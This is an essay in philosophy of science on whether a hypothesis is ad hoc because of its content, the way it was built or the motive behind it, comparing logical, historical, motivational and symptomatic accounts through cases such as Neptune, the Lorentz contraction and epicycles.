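# Whether ad hocness depends on a hypothesis's content or on why it was proposed

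## What calling a hypothesis ad hoc can mean

An ad hoc hypothesis is one that someone introduces to deal with a particular difficulty, most often an observation that conflicts with a theory they would like to keep. In science and philosophy, the term is usually a criticism, meaning that the hypothesis serves to rescue a theory and is worse for that reason. Philosophers of science debated the notion most intensively from the late 1950s to the 1980s, as Smid recounts in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2022). Karl Popper prompted much of this debate. He distinguished scientific theories by their openness to refutation, and he saw that a determined defender can always escape refutation by adding another hypothesis. The participants never agreed on where the fault lies. Some located it in the content of the hypothesis, some in how its author constructed it, and some in the author's motive.

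### Auxiliary hypotheses and failed predictions

Rescues are possible because a general theory rarely yields an observable prediction by itself. *Moving Too Fast*, an article on the making of an ad hoc hypothesis, gives the example of testing Newton's law of gravitation against the moon's motion. Astronomers must first work out how far the moon is from the Earth and from the sun, and to do so they assume, among other things, that light travels in straight lines. Such assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses, and a theory needs them in addition to its central claims to have any testable consequence.

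A theory T and a set of auxiliary hypotheses A together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, then T or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Philosophers call an observation that conflicts with T and A an anomaly.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this point in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a case from optics. Newton's emission theory held that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles. Together with assumptions about the forces that air and water exert on the projectiles, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had first proposed such a test, thought this result would rule out the projectiles for good. Duhem disagreed, because Foucault had refuted a whole system of assumptions, and the mistake could just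 as well lie in the ones about forces. He thought that physicists who cared enough to try could have built an optics of projectiles that agreed with Foucault's measurement. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

When two physicists face the same anomaly, one may keep the fundamental assumptions and add corrections while the other rejects those assumptions, without either being illogical. Duhem left the choice to what he called "good sense", which he admitted was vague and slow to produce agreement. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the emission theory of light for years with corrections and accessory hypotheses, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not compel him to. Duhem also thought that vanity clouds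 good sense by making a physicist too lenient towards his own system. Motive was thus part of the discussion early on, but Duhem treated it as a cause of poor judgement in the physicist, not as a defect in the hypothesis.

Scientists can legitimately change an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory. The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working independently, kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet. They postulated another planet whose pull would account for the deviation, and observers found it in 1846. Any objection to such a change must therefore rest on more than the fact that it saves a theory.

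### The ordinary sense and the pejorative sense

The Latin phrase "ad hoc" means "for this", and Merriam-Webster defines the English adjective as "formed or used for specific or immediate problems or needs". This ordinary sense implies no fault. An ad hoc committee has a narrower job than a standing one, but Votsis points out in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* (2016) that this does not make it less desirable.

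To call a hypothesis ad hoc in the pejorative sense is also to criticise it. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, lists some of the pejorative shades of meaning: arbitrary, fabricated, makeshift and stop-gap. Someone who resorts to ad hoc measures in this sense is tinkering with something that should be overhauled or discarded. Scientists have used the term both ways. In a survey of their writings that Votsis quotes, the historian Gerald Holton found that scientists accepted some ad hoc hypotheses, calling them "reasonable", "natural" or "elegant", and rejected others as "artificial", "contrived" or "ugly". Philosophers' usage also varies. Votsis notes that Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober reserve the term for bad revisions, while Adolf Grünbaum holds only that certain uses of it are derogatory.

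The Neptune hypothesis shows why the two senses need separate labels. In *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, Worrall (2003) considers it clearly ad hoc in the first sense, since Adams and Le Verrier proposed it specifically to remove a conflict between theory and data. He sees nothing wrong with that in itself. The hypothesis was not objectionably ad hoc because it had extra content, implying that astronomers would find a planet with roughly a particular mass and orbit.

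The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) says more bluntly that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc in the ordinary sense has "nothing to do with the content of the hypothesis" and depends simply on the motivation of the scientist who proposes it. The entry adds that it is unclear why anyone should find such a motivation suspicious. This is probably right about the Merriam-Webster definition, but the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which Votsis uses, has "for a particular purpose only", where "only" may describe either what the maker intended or what the thing is good for. Votsis takes it in the second way when he links ordinary usage to Popper's, on the grounds that a hypothesis with no testable content beyond the observation it explains can serve no purpose other than explaining that observation. On that reading, even in the dictionary sense, whether a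 hypothesis is ad hoc has something to do with its content.

Smid also denies that "ad hoc" has many meanings, but for a different reason. He sets the neutral use aside and argues that the pejorative term has a single sense across fields. One can write that Lorentz once proposed an ad hoc solution and so did Tarski, and the sentence reads naturally, although Lorentz was a physicist and Tarski a logician. By contrast, "Jane tried to run the marathon and Anna did too" sounds wrong if Jane wanted to race and Anna wanted to organise the event. The test is good evidence that critics in physics and logic are making the same complaint, but it doesn't show which features of a case would justify that complaint, and most of the disagreement is about those features.

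### Content, data and aim

Suppose Anna believes that her bus company is punctual and that her bus will reach her stop at 8:10 as long as the road is clear. On Tuesday it comes at 8:30. Anna could doubt her watch, but she says that roadworks must have closed Mill Street that morning and that the diversion takes twenty minutes. A neighbour calls this explanation ad hoc. Anna has no evidence for it apart from the late bus, she picked the twenty minutes to match the delay, and she offers it because she does not want to be wrong about the company.

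The neighbour might be objecting to the hypothesis's content. That objection would apply if Anna, with the same evidence and the same wish, had instead proposed that some hindrance held up the 8:10 for twenty minutes and left no other trace. Nobody could check that hypothesis except by noting again that the bus was late. The objection has little force against the roadworks hypothesis, because anyone can check it by ringing the council or asking passengers on other routes through Mill Street.

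In a second version of the case, Anna proposes the same roadworks hypothesis, word for word, and is just as keen to protect the company, but she builds it from different data. On Monday evening she looks for anything that might embarrass the company the next day. She finds the council's notice of the closure, measures the diversion on a map, and calculates a delay of twenty minutes before any bus is late. Because she didn't use Tuesday's delay to build the hypothesis, philosophers call that delay use-novel evidence, and many of them think such evidence supports a hypothesis better than evidence its author worked from. But the second Anna also has the notice, which the first Anna lacked, and philosophers disagree about whether the order of construction matters once such differences are taken into account.

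The aim can also vary by itself. Ben waits at the same stop and has no opinion about the bus company, but he wants to know whether to leave home earlier on Wednesday. From the same late bus he infers the same closure of Mill Street and the same twenty minutes. His hypothesis has the same content as Anna's original one and rests on the same data; only the purpose differs. If the neighbour calls Anna's version ad hoc but not Ben's, the neighbour is objecting to Anna's motive.

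Votsis gives a more abstract pair of cases. Two scientists independently arrive at the same hypothesis, which explains two observations, but only one of them set out to explain the second observation. He argues that if ad hocness bears on what anyone should believe, it cannot vary from person to person in this way. However, his example does not separate aiming to explain an observation from using it to build the hypothesis, since a scientist who does the first will normally also do the second. In most real cases the two occur together, and often the hypothesis is also uninformative. This is presumably why critics rarely specify which of the three they mean.

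### Popper's definition and the question it leaves

In his best-known definition, from 1974, Popper calls a conjecture ad hoc if "it is introduced … to explain a particular difficulty ...". In the omitted words, which Bamford supplies, Popper compares such a conjecture with the Neptune hypothesis, which was also introduced to explain a particular difficulty but could be tested independently.

The first half of the definition concerns purpose, meaning when someone proposed the hypothesis and what they wanted it to do. The second half concerns content, because a hypothesis is independently testable if it has testable consequences other than the observation it was meant to explain, and those consequences do not depend on anyone's wishes. Bamford calls the result "a mixture of the psychological and the logical" and finds it odd because Popper usually insisted, correctly in Bamford's view, on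 keeping the two apart. Bamford also shows that Popper did not stick to the definition. Popper wrote elsewhere that astronomers introduced the outer planet "ad hoc", but the planet is his model of a hypothesis that is not ad hoc by the 1974 definition, so he must have been using the term in its ordinary sense.

In the bus case, Anna's roadworks meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so Popper would not count them as ad hoc. Her traceless hindrance meets both. If Ben suggested the traceless hindrance when no theory was in trouble, it would no longer meet the first half, so Popper would not call it ad hoc, although it would be just as uninformative. This suggests that the criticism in calling a hypothesis ad hoc is mainly that it meets the second half. The first half still matters, because "independently" has to mean independently of something, and here it means independently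 of the difficulty that prompted the hypothesis.

A definition of this kind does not yet explain why anyone should think less of the hypotheses it picks out. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, requires any account of ad hocness to explain this. The everyday notion of a hypothesis introduced solely to save a theory concerns motivation, but philosophers need a reason to avoid such hypotheses when they choose between theories. The purpose of saving a theory cannot be the whole reason. Schindler, following the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, finds no evidence that astronomers of the 1840s regarded the postulation of Neptune as ad hoc or in any way unsound.

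An ad hoc hypothesis can be true, so falsity cannot be the reason either. Smid considers the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Suppose a defender amends the theory to exclude the bread in that village that month. The exception is true, and any acceptable successor to the theory will have to allow for it. Yet Smid regards the amendment as a paradigm case of an ad hoc hypothesis, and most readers will probably agree.

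So the question that a good account must answer is why an ad hoc hypothesis is worse, given that it may be true and that scientists often do well to protect a theory. There are four main kinds of answer:

- On a **logical account**, the content of the hypothesis and its relations to theory, evidence and background knowledge settle whether it is ad hoc.
- On a **historical account**, what matters is how its author built it, and above all which data the author used.
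- On a **motivational account**, it is the proposer's aim that makes a hypothesis ad hoc, typically the aim of saving a theory from refutation.
- On a **symptomatic account**, history and motive do not make a hypothesis defective, but they are evidence that it may be.

These accounts differ on the case of Anna and Ben, who have the same roadworks hypothesis and the same data. On a motivational account, Anna's hypothesis can be ad hoc even if Ben's is not. On a logical or historical account, either both are ad hoc or neither is. On a symptomatic account, the neighbour may have reason to be warier of Anna's version until he rings the council.

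## The view that ad hocness is a fault in the hypothesis itself

A logical account treats Anna's and Ben's hypotheses alike. Its defenders start from the claim that how well an observation supports a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis asserts, what the observation is, and what people already know about the world. Evidence E supports hypothesis H to the extent that P(H | E & B), the probability of H given E and background knowledge B, exceeds P(H | B). Neither expression has a separate term for when or why someone proposed H. So if ad hocness makes a hypothesis less worthy of belief, the defect must lie in H itself or in how H relates to E, to B and to the theory it protects.

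### Why the date of a proposal should not matter

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued for this position in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). People are often more impressed by a hypothesis proposed before the data came in than by one devised to fit them. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes called this virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". It seems real, he argued, because someone who proposes a hypothesis before examining the cases usually has some ground for it in earlier knowledge. That ground adds to the support from the cases, so the hypothesis is stronger than one that rests on the cases alone. A mere guess made before the data came in has no such additional support.

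Keynes tested this view on an example from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who held the opposite view. Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and found a regularity in their ages at death. If you subtract the smaller digit of each age from the larger and divide the result by three, the remainder is always one. For a poet who died at 84, for example, 8 − 4 = 4, which leaves a remainder of one. Peirce concluded that nobody may use cases to prove a generalisation that only those cases suggested. Keynes agreed that the law of poets' ages is worthless, but he argued that this is because it rests on very few instances, it has no connection with the rest of our knowledge, and everyone already knows that poets do not die by such rules. On his account, the law would have been no better if Peirce had guessed it before opening the dictionary. Keynes allowed that the order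 of events might deserve attention when an investigator's impartiality is in doubt, but he saw no logical basis for a general rule.

Carl Hempel took the same view in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). He argued that, logically, the support for a hypothesis depends only on what it asserts and what the data are, and that which came first is a purely historical question. This sounds natural given a distinction Hans Reichenbach had drawn in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery, in which a thinker arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which people assess the grounds for it. A chemist may think of a molecular structure in a dream, but chemists still have to test it with the same experiments as any other.

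Reichenbach's distinction does not settle the matter alone, because someone who thinks that the data used to build a hypothesis affect its support will say that their use is a matter of justification. Colin Howson's argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more direct. Once a hypothesis has been stated, its content is fixed, and nothing about its author can change whether a given fact contradicts it. Leplin likewise could not see how a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" could bear on the standing of the theory.

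Schindler argues that the wish to save a theory explains why someone used a hypothesis but not why the hypothesis is deficient. This is a reason to look for the fault in the hypothesis's content, but it leaves open what the fault is, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

### Independent tests

Popper proposed that the fault is a lack of independent testability. Worrall finds a nearly pure example in the work of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a comet, which later became the planet Venus, repeatedly passed close to the Earth in biblical times and parted the Red Sea. Disasters on that scale should appear in the records of other literate cultures, but they are missing from some of them. Velikovsky proposed that the events had traumatised the scribes of certain cultures into collective amnesia. He attributed this amnesia to exactly those cultures that had good records with no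 catastrophes in them. His amended theory therefore agrees with the records but yields no new prediction that could be checked against further historical records.

Popper had two reasons for thinking this a fault. If an added hypothesis implies nothing except the troublesome observation, it removes one possible refutation of the theory and adds no new ones, so the theory becomes less falsifiable. He also thought that such explanations are nearly circular, since the only reason to believe in the hindrance would be the late bus it is supposed to explain. Bamford rejected the charge of circularity because the late bus is evidence for the hindrance, but the hindrance explains the lateness and is not evidence for it.

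The most damaging case for Popper is the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction hypothesis. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that bodies shrink in their direction of travel through the ether, by just enough to hide this motion. Einstein called the hypothesis ad hoc, and Popper used it as his example of an untestable rescue. But as Schindler recounts, Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it had a testable consequence of its own. The Kennedy–Thorndike experiment, which examined the effect of the apparatus's velocity and not just its orientation, had already refuted that consequence. Popper conceded the point.

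Untestable hypotheses are not always ad hoc either. Smid notes that experiments can't test most hypotheses in philosophy, mathematics or history, and that nobody he knows of calls string theory ad hoc on the grounds that physicists can't currently test it.

Popper's wider claim, that good revisions increase a theory's content while ad hoc ones do not, ran into a logical difficulty. On one definition, a theory's content is the set of everything it implies. When a scientist keeps the theory T but replaces an auxiliary hypothesis A with an incompatible one, A′, the old combination T & A implies that A′ is false, but T & A′, if consistent, does not. The old content is therefore never part of the new content, however fruitful the revision. Popper also measured the content of T numerically, as 1 − P(T), so that bolder theories have more content. But he held that every universal theory has a probability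 of zero, so they all have a content of 1. Worrall credits Grünbaum with showing in 1976 that none of Popper's five non-numerical definitions of content supports his claim. Worrall's own repair counts only correct predictions that differ from the data used to build the new auxiliary, so his account is no longer purely logical.

### Independent support

A natural amendment is to require actual support, not just the possibility of a test. On this account, which Schindler considers the most popular among philosophers, a hypothesis is ad hoc if nothing supports it except the evidence that prompted it. The contraction hypothesis counts as ad hoc because its independent consequence turned out to be false. Anna's roadworks hypothesis also counts as ad hoc until someone confirms the roadworks with the council.

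The usual test case is the "Gosse dodge", named after the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse. When fossils seem to undermine creationism, the creationist replies that God put them in the rocks, perhaps to test our faith. According to Schindler, Worrall holds that this move is ad hoc because it lacks independent support. Eric Barnes asked what would happen if the creationist made the claim about all fossils, including those nobody has found yet. Every new fossil would then agree with the hypothesis and seem to support it independently of the fossils that prompted it, yet the hypothesis is surely just as ad hoc as before.

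Schindler, who uses this objection, mentions two replies and has some sympathy with both. One is that the creationist's claim is too vague to be a scientific hypothesis at all. The other is that one more fossil is too similar to the earlier ones to count as independent evidence. The second reply seems right as far as it goes, because a new fossil is also what one would expect if fossils formed in the ordinary way, so it gives no reason to prefer the creationist's claim. But a defender who makes this reply must explain how different evidence has to be to count as independent, and "no independent support" was meant to be the simple criterion.

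A harder case comes from real astronomy. Planets generally drift eastward against the stars but sometimes move backwards for a while. Ptolemaic astronomers explained this by having each planet ride on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth. "Adding an epicycle" has become a byword for ad hoc repair. But Worrall points out that the epicycle also brings the planet closest to the Earth in the middle of its backward motion. If nearer planets look brighter, the planet should be at its brightest then, and it is, so the epicycle had independent support. Worrall concludes that epicycles deserve a better reputation. Only those who agree with him, and so reject the view that epicycles were ad hoc, can keep the criterion.

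Some hypotheses that seem acceptable also count as ad hoc by this criterion. Astronomers explain the redshift of a galaxy's light by the galaxy's speed, but Smid notes that they have little evidence for that speed apart from the redshift. Similarly, before anyone had seen Neptune, astronomers had little evidence for the planet apart from the observations it was proposed to explain.

### Unrelated parts

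To defeat Popper's criterion, Votsis adds an unrelated testable law to an ad hoc hypothesis. Suppose someone explains lightning by the hypothesis that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry, and lights up the sky with thunderbolts whenever he is angry. If we add the law that objects falling freely near the Earth's surface accelerate at roughly 9.81 metres per second squared, the combined hypothesis has plenty of testable content besides lightning, and experiments have confirmed some of it, but it is no less ad hoc than before. The same method defeats the demand for independent support, as long as support for one part of a hypothesis counts as support for the whole.

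What is wrong with the combination is that its parts have nothing to do with each other. Votsis calls such hypotheses "monstrous", after Frankenstein's monster, and tries to measure the fault. In outline, he considers everything of substance that follows from one part (call any such consequence α) and everything of substance that follows from the other (β). The two parts are disjointed if every such pair meets three conditions:

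- α and β share no consequence that is even partly true.
- They are probabilistically independent, so that P(α | β) = P(α).
- They do not jointly imply an elementary fact that neither of them implies alone.

When two parts are disjointed, evidence for one does not support the other. For example, dropping a stone confirms the law of free fall but provides no evidence about Zeus.

Votsis considers every way of dividing a hypothesis's content between two propositions, because how monstrous the hypothesis is should not depend on which division is chosen. For each division, he counts the disjointed pairs, d, and all the pairs, t. The score is the sum of the d's divided by the sum of the t's, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

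A simplified count illustrates this for Zeus. Let *p* be the claim that Zeus exists and is sometimes angry, *q* the claim that he lights up the sky whenever he is angry, and *r* the law of free fall. The count leaves out compounds such as *p* & *r*. *p* and *q* are related because together they imply that the sky sometimes lights up, which neither implies alone. The law *r* is unrelated to both.

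| Division | Pairs across the division | Disjointed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* / *r* | 2 | 2 |
| *p*, *r* / *q* | 2 | 1 |
| *q*, *r* / *p* | 2 | 1 |

The score is 4/6, or two thirds. Without the law of free fall, the only pair is *p* with *q* and the score is 0, so the measure detects the padding.

But the original story about Zeus passes this test, though it was supposed to be ad hoc before anyone added to it. Votsis maintains that lightning confirms only the claim that there is lightning, not the claim that Zeus exists. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the third condition, which seems to connect Zeus's anger and his habits through the lightning they explain.

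Votsis acknowledges other limits. The probabilities in his definition are true frequencies or propensities in the world, which people seldom know, so the measure is impractical as it stands. It also doesn't reflect how strongly two related parts are related. And he expects almost every hypothesis to be monstrous to some extent. He compares his measure with minimum description length, a principle from computer science that favours the hypothesis with the shortest total statement, including any list of exceptions. It is easier to apply and gives a theory a worse score for each exception that someone writes in by hand, but Votsis objects that it favours brevity whatever the facts are like. He does not claim to have defined ad hocness. Monstrousness is a fault that many ad hoc hypotheses have, and he would rather study it than argue about what "ad hoc" means.

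### A reason from theory

Schindler argues that ad hoc hypotheses are faulty because they are arbitrary. Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis H to save a theory T from refutation by some data. On his definition, H is ad hoc if the data are evidence for H but neither T nor the accepted background theories give any good reason to believe H rather than its denial. T may give such a reason by logically implying H, explaining why H should be true, or ruling out the alternatives. The theory that supplies the reason must itself have empirical support, since otherwise a defender could invent a second theory just to make H seem justified.

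His main example is the motion of Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28 and 47 degrees from the sun, respectively. Ptolemaic astronomers got this result by assuming that the centres of these planets' epicycles always stay on the line between the Earth and the sun. Nothing else in their system, or in the physics of the time, gave a reason for this assumption. In the Copernican system the two planets orbit the sun inside the Earth's orbit, so an observer on Earth can never see them far from the sun. Copernicus complained that his predecessors had made "a monster rather than a man" by assembling a figure from limbs that did not match.

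This account explains why the contraction hypothesis seemed ad hoc although physicists could test it. Lorentz could derive the contraction only by assuming that motion changes the forces between molecules just as it changes electrical forces, and he admitted that he had no reason to assume this. The account also explains why he later told Einstein that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed that assumption more, since the assumption offered a theoretical reason for the contraction without adding a new test.

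The difficulty is which facts may be combined with T to give a reason for the hypothesis. Schindler says the Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc because Newtonian mechanics, given the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, gave good reason to believe in another planet. Those irregularities were the anomaly itself. If the anomaly may be used in this way, the bus company's punctuality can give a reason for Anna's traceless hindrance: her bus arrives on time when the road is clear, it did not arrive on time, so something blocked the road. The inference is valid, but the hindrance still looks like a clear case of an ad hoc hypothesis. Schindler could reply that a good reason must favour this particular obstacle over others, but inferring a planet from the orbit of Uranus also required more than Newton's laws, and he does not say exactly how much more is enough.

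### An explanation of what went wrong

For Smid, the fault is a failure to explain. In his terms, a solution diagnoses a problem if it explains how the problem arose. The solution may also need a further explanation of why it works. It is ad hoc if it lacks either explanation and it is reasonable to demand both.

He develops the definition through the deaths at Pont-Saint-Esprit. Excluding that village's bread from the theory that all bread nourishes removes the contradiction but leaves the deaths unexplained. The defender could instead say that the bread contained ergot, and that bread containing ergot does not nourish. This is a diagnosis, but a listener who has never heard of ergot will want to know why ergot matters. If the defender says only that the bread contained some poison, the listener understands why it did harm but not what was in it. Saying that the bread contained ergot, and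 that ergot is a poison, gives both a specific diagnosis and an explanation.

Unlike most others, Smid's definition also covers problems that involve no observations. Early set theorists assumed that every meaningful description picks out a set, and Bertrand Russell showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction when applied to the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. One could amend the assumption to cover every description except those that lead to a contradiction. The amendment is general and deals with all such paradoxes, but it does not explain why some descriptions fail to pick out a set. A general solution can therefore still be ad hoc. Many philosophers prefer the idea that sets form in stages, each using only sets from earlier stages, because it explains why the paradoxical set never appears.

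Applying Smid's definition requires judging when it is reasonable to demand an explanation, and he acknowledges that he has no theory of this. In his example from set theory, he reads the philosopher Penelope Maddy as arguing that the standard axioms need no explanation from a prior notion of a set, and need only be simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, free from contradiction. If she is right, the axioms are not ad hoc, but they may be if her critics are right. Both sides can accept Smid's definition, but it will not help them settle the dispute.

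### The same sentence beside different theories

These candidates all concern content, but none of them is a property that a sentence has by itself. A hypothesis lacks independent support, or a theoretical reason, only in relation to some theory, evidence and background knowledge. The sentence "Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the sun" is the same in both systems of astronomy, but only Ptolemy's needs a special assumption to account for it. Explaining this difference requires comparing the theories, but not knowing the astronomers' motives.

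The status of a hypothesis can also change while its wording stays the same. To account for the radiation that hot bodies emit, Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, and he was not very happy about it. Physicists then worked for decades on a theory that would give good reasons for the proposal. For Schindler, a theory that provides such reasons makes the hypothesis no longer ad hoc, even though it changes nothing about Planck's state of mind when he proposed it.

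Copernicus had a similar problem. If the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could see this shift. He answered that the stars must be much further away than people thought. Schindler counts this answer as ad hoc at the time because it clashed with accepted astronomy. Astronomers observed the shift in the nineteenth century, and they now accept that the stars are very far away.

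J. Christopher Hunt draws a different lesson from such changes. He argues that ad hocness is largely subjective, since scientists disagree about it with each other and with their own earlier opinions. But scientists would also disagree if ad hocness were a relation between a hypothesis and background knowledge, because their background knowledge differs. Two scientists may then reach opposite verdicts, each correct relative to its own assumptions. Schindler adds that scientists can be wrong about ad hocness, for instance when they miss a connection between the hypothesis and an established theory.

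A logical account faces a difficulty, however, because it has to specify whose background knowledge counts. If it is what people knew when someone proposed the hypothesis, then the date matters. According to Worrall, Grünbaum raised the related question of whether a hypothesis should get credit for tests that are possible in principle or only for tests that somebody has thought of. A defender can accept that the date matters in this limited way, since it determines what people knew and does so equally for everyone. Anna and Ben, standing at the same stop on the same Tuesday with the same knowledge, would therefore still get the same verdict.

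### No agreed criterion

The proposed criteria classify actual cases differently. The contraction hypothesis passes Popper's test but fails Schindler's and Smid's. The tale of Zeus with the law of free fall added also passes Popper's test, while Votsis's measure counts the addition as ad hoc but apparently not the tale itself. Leplin's 1975 definition combines several conditions, five by Votsis's count and twelve by Schindler's, but neither of them accepts it.

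Philosophers have offered different reasons why it is so hard to agree on a definition of ad hocness. Votsis thinks that people's intuitions about examples conflict, so no set of examples could decide between the definitions. Smid suggests that philosophers define ad hocness differently because they have different ideas of what a good explanation is.

Hempel did not expect a precise criterion of ad hocness, and Grünbaum was inclined to agree. *Testing hypotheses (cont.)*, a set of university lecture notes on Hempel, uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning bodies release. Metals gain weight when they burn, so defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. The notes define an ad hoc hypothesis as one introduced for "the sole purpose" of saving a hypothesis from adverse evidence, and they attribute to Hempel the view that people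 propose such hypotheses out of a desire to protect a favoured idea. If the notes summarise him fairly, even Hempel had to refer to purpose to identify ad hoc hypotheses, although he thought a hypothesis's history was irrelevant to its support.

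## The view that it depends on how the hypothesis was built

Historical accounts respond to a weakness in the idea that data support any theory that fits them. Early in the nineteenth century, the wave theory of light correctly predicted the light and dark bands, called fringes, that appear when light passes through slits or past edges. As Worrall (2006) recounts in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, some who thought that light consists of particles responded by postulating a force that opaque objects exert on passing particles, and others suggested that the fringes arise in the observer's eye. Nobody worked out the force in full, but in principle a formula for it could include enough adjustable quantities to match any finite set of fringes.

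Worrall, in a passage quoted in *Objectivity in confirmation* (Votsis 2013), points out that one can build any core idea into a system with the right consequences. If having those consequences were all that mattered, evidence would never give anyone a reason to prefer one core idea to another. Something besides fit with the evidence must therefore count, and defenders of a historical account look to how the fit came about. If a theorist shaped a hypothesis around an observation, the two were bound to agree, so their agreement seems to be no achievement.

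### Which facts count as new

The terms of this debate come from Alan Musgrave's *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974). On a logical theory of confirmation, whether evidence supports a hypothesis depends only on the logical relations between them. On a historical theory, it also depends on background knowledge, and a fact that belongs to background knowledge can't support the hypothesis. Musgrave distinguished three versions of the historical theory, which differ over what belongs to background knowledge. Only one of them makes this depend on how the theorist built the hypothesis.

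On the strictly temporal version, background knowledge includes everything scientists knew when someone proposed the theory. This conflicts with the famous case of Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists count it as strong evidence for his theory.

Musgrave himself preferred to compare a theory with its best current rival, so that only facts the rival does not imply can support the theory. Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. Worrall objects that, on Musgrave's version, this fact supported Newton's theory in 1900 and stopped supporting it once Einstein's theory appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the Earth's motion had changed. Worrall concludes that Musgrave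 confused whether a fact supports a theory with whether it gives a reason to prefer that theory to a rival. A fact that both theories explain can support both without giving a reason to prefer either.

The remaining version, the heuristic view, comes from Elie Zahar, who was developing the ideas of Imre Lakatos. Lakatos described science as a contest between research programmes. The members of a programme keep a hard core of central claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it, and Lakatos thought an adjustment acceptable only if it predicted novel facts. According to *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), Lakatos would also want to know whether someone had developed a hypothesis deliberately to spare a theory from refutation. But Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, finds that Lakatos wavered over what "novel" meant. If it meant "previously unknown", Mercury's orbit could not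 support Einstein's theory, because the orbit was already known. If it included any old fact that a theory explained in a new way, even the most fantastic ad hoc explanation would meet Lakatos's condition.

Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the theorist built the hypothesis to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a hypothesis ad hoc in one sense if it had no novel consequences compared with its predecessor, and in another if observers had verified none of them. Since novelty depends on which problem the theorist was trying to solve, ad hocness in both senses does too.

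Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar's definition does not match his main example. The definition concerns what a theorist was trying to explain, whereas Zahar cited Mercury's orbit because he believed that Einstein had not used it in building his theory. Gardner called a fact problem-novel if the theorist was not trying to explain it, and use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. A fact can be use-novel without being problem-novel. Suppose Anna sets out on Tuesday evening to explain why her bus was twenty minutes late, finds the council's notice about Mill Street, and works out the length of the diversion from a map. The delay is what she wanted to explain, but she got her figure from the map and not from the delay. A fact can also be problem-novel without being use-novel, as when a theorist uses a familiar measurement to set a constant while trying to explain something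 else.

Gardner settled on a third criterion, that a fact is novel if the theorist did not know it when constructing the theory. He reasoned that people who know a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing. Even the case of Mercury is uncertain. Votsis mentions two letters, cited by John Earman and Clark Glymour, in which Einstein wrote that he had used Mercury's orbit to choose between versions of his theory. But Carrier points out that under this criterion, if two scientists propose the same hypothesis on the same evidence, the one who knows less gets more credit.

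All three criteria require information about theorists that is often hard to get. *State of the field* notes that it is fairly easy to establish whether a prediction came before an observation, but harder to establish whether a scientist used the observation. Carrier illustrates the difficulty with Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning substances combine with oxygen. Historians have traced the theory to a paper on sulphur and phosphorus, to the disappearance of strongly heated diamonds, to the gas that escapes when chemists turn metal oxides back into metal, to the composition of acids, and to the weight that metals gain when they burn. If the escaping gas led Lavoisier to his theory, then on Zahar's criterion it cannot support the theory, but the gain in weight can. The verdicts are reversed if the gain in weight led him to it.

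Zahar could reply that a fact may matter even if nobody can discover it, and that a theory with as much evidence as Lavoisier's would lose little support without one item. But chemists were able to assess the oxygen theory without knowing which problem had led Lavoisier to it. A historical account has to explain how they could do this if what supports the theory depends on which problem it was.

### A fit that could not fail

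The best argument for the heuristic view comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that facts built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere develops this into an account of tests as real processes with physical probabilities of going right or wrong. On this account, a good test is likely to lead people to accept a true hypothesis and reject a false one.

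His main example is Augustin Fresnel's work on diffraction, the spreading of light at edges, which won a French Academy of Sciences prize. The wave model Fresnel submitted agreed with the known pattern of fringes behind a straight edge, but this did not persuade Pierre-Simon Laplace, Siméon Denis Poisson and Jean-Baptiste Biot, who favoured a particle theory of light and formed a majority of the judges. Poisson then worked out that the model implied a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, which the judges did not expect. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and the judges dropped their opposition.

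Giere thinks they reasoned well. Fresnel had refused to consider any model that gave the wrong pattern for a straight edge, so any model he submitted would have given the right one, whether or not it was correct about diffraction in general. He had not selected his model using the spot, so a false model would probably have failed Poisson's test.

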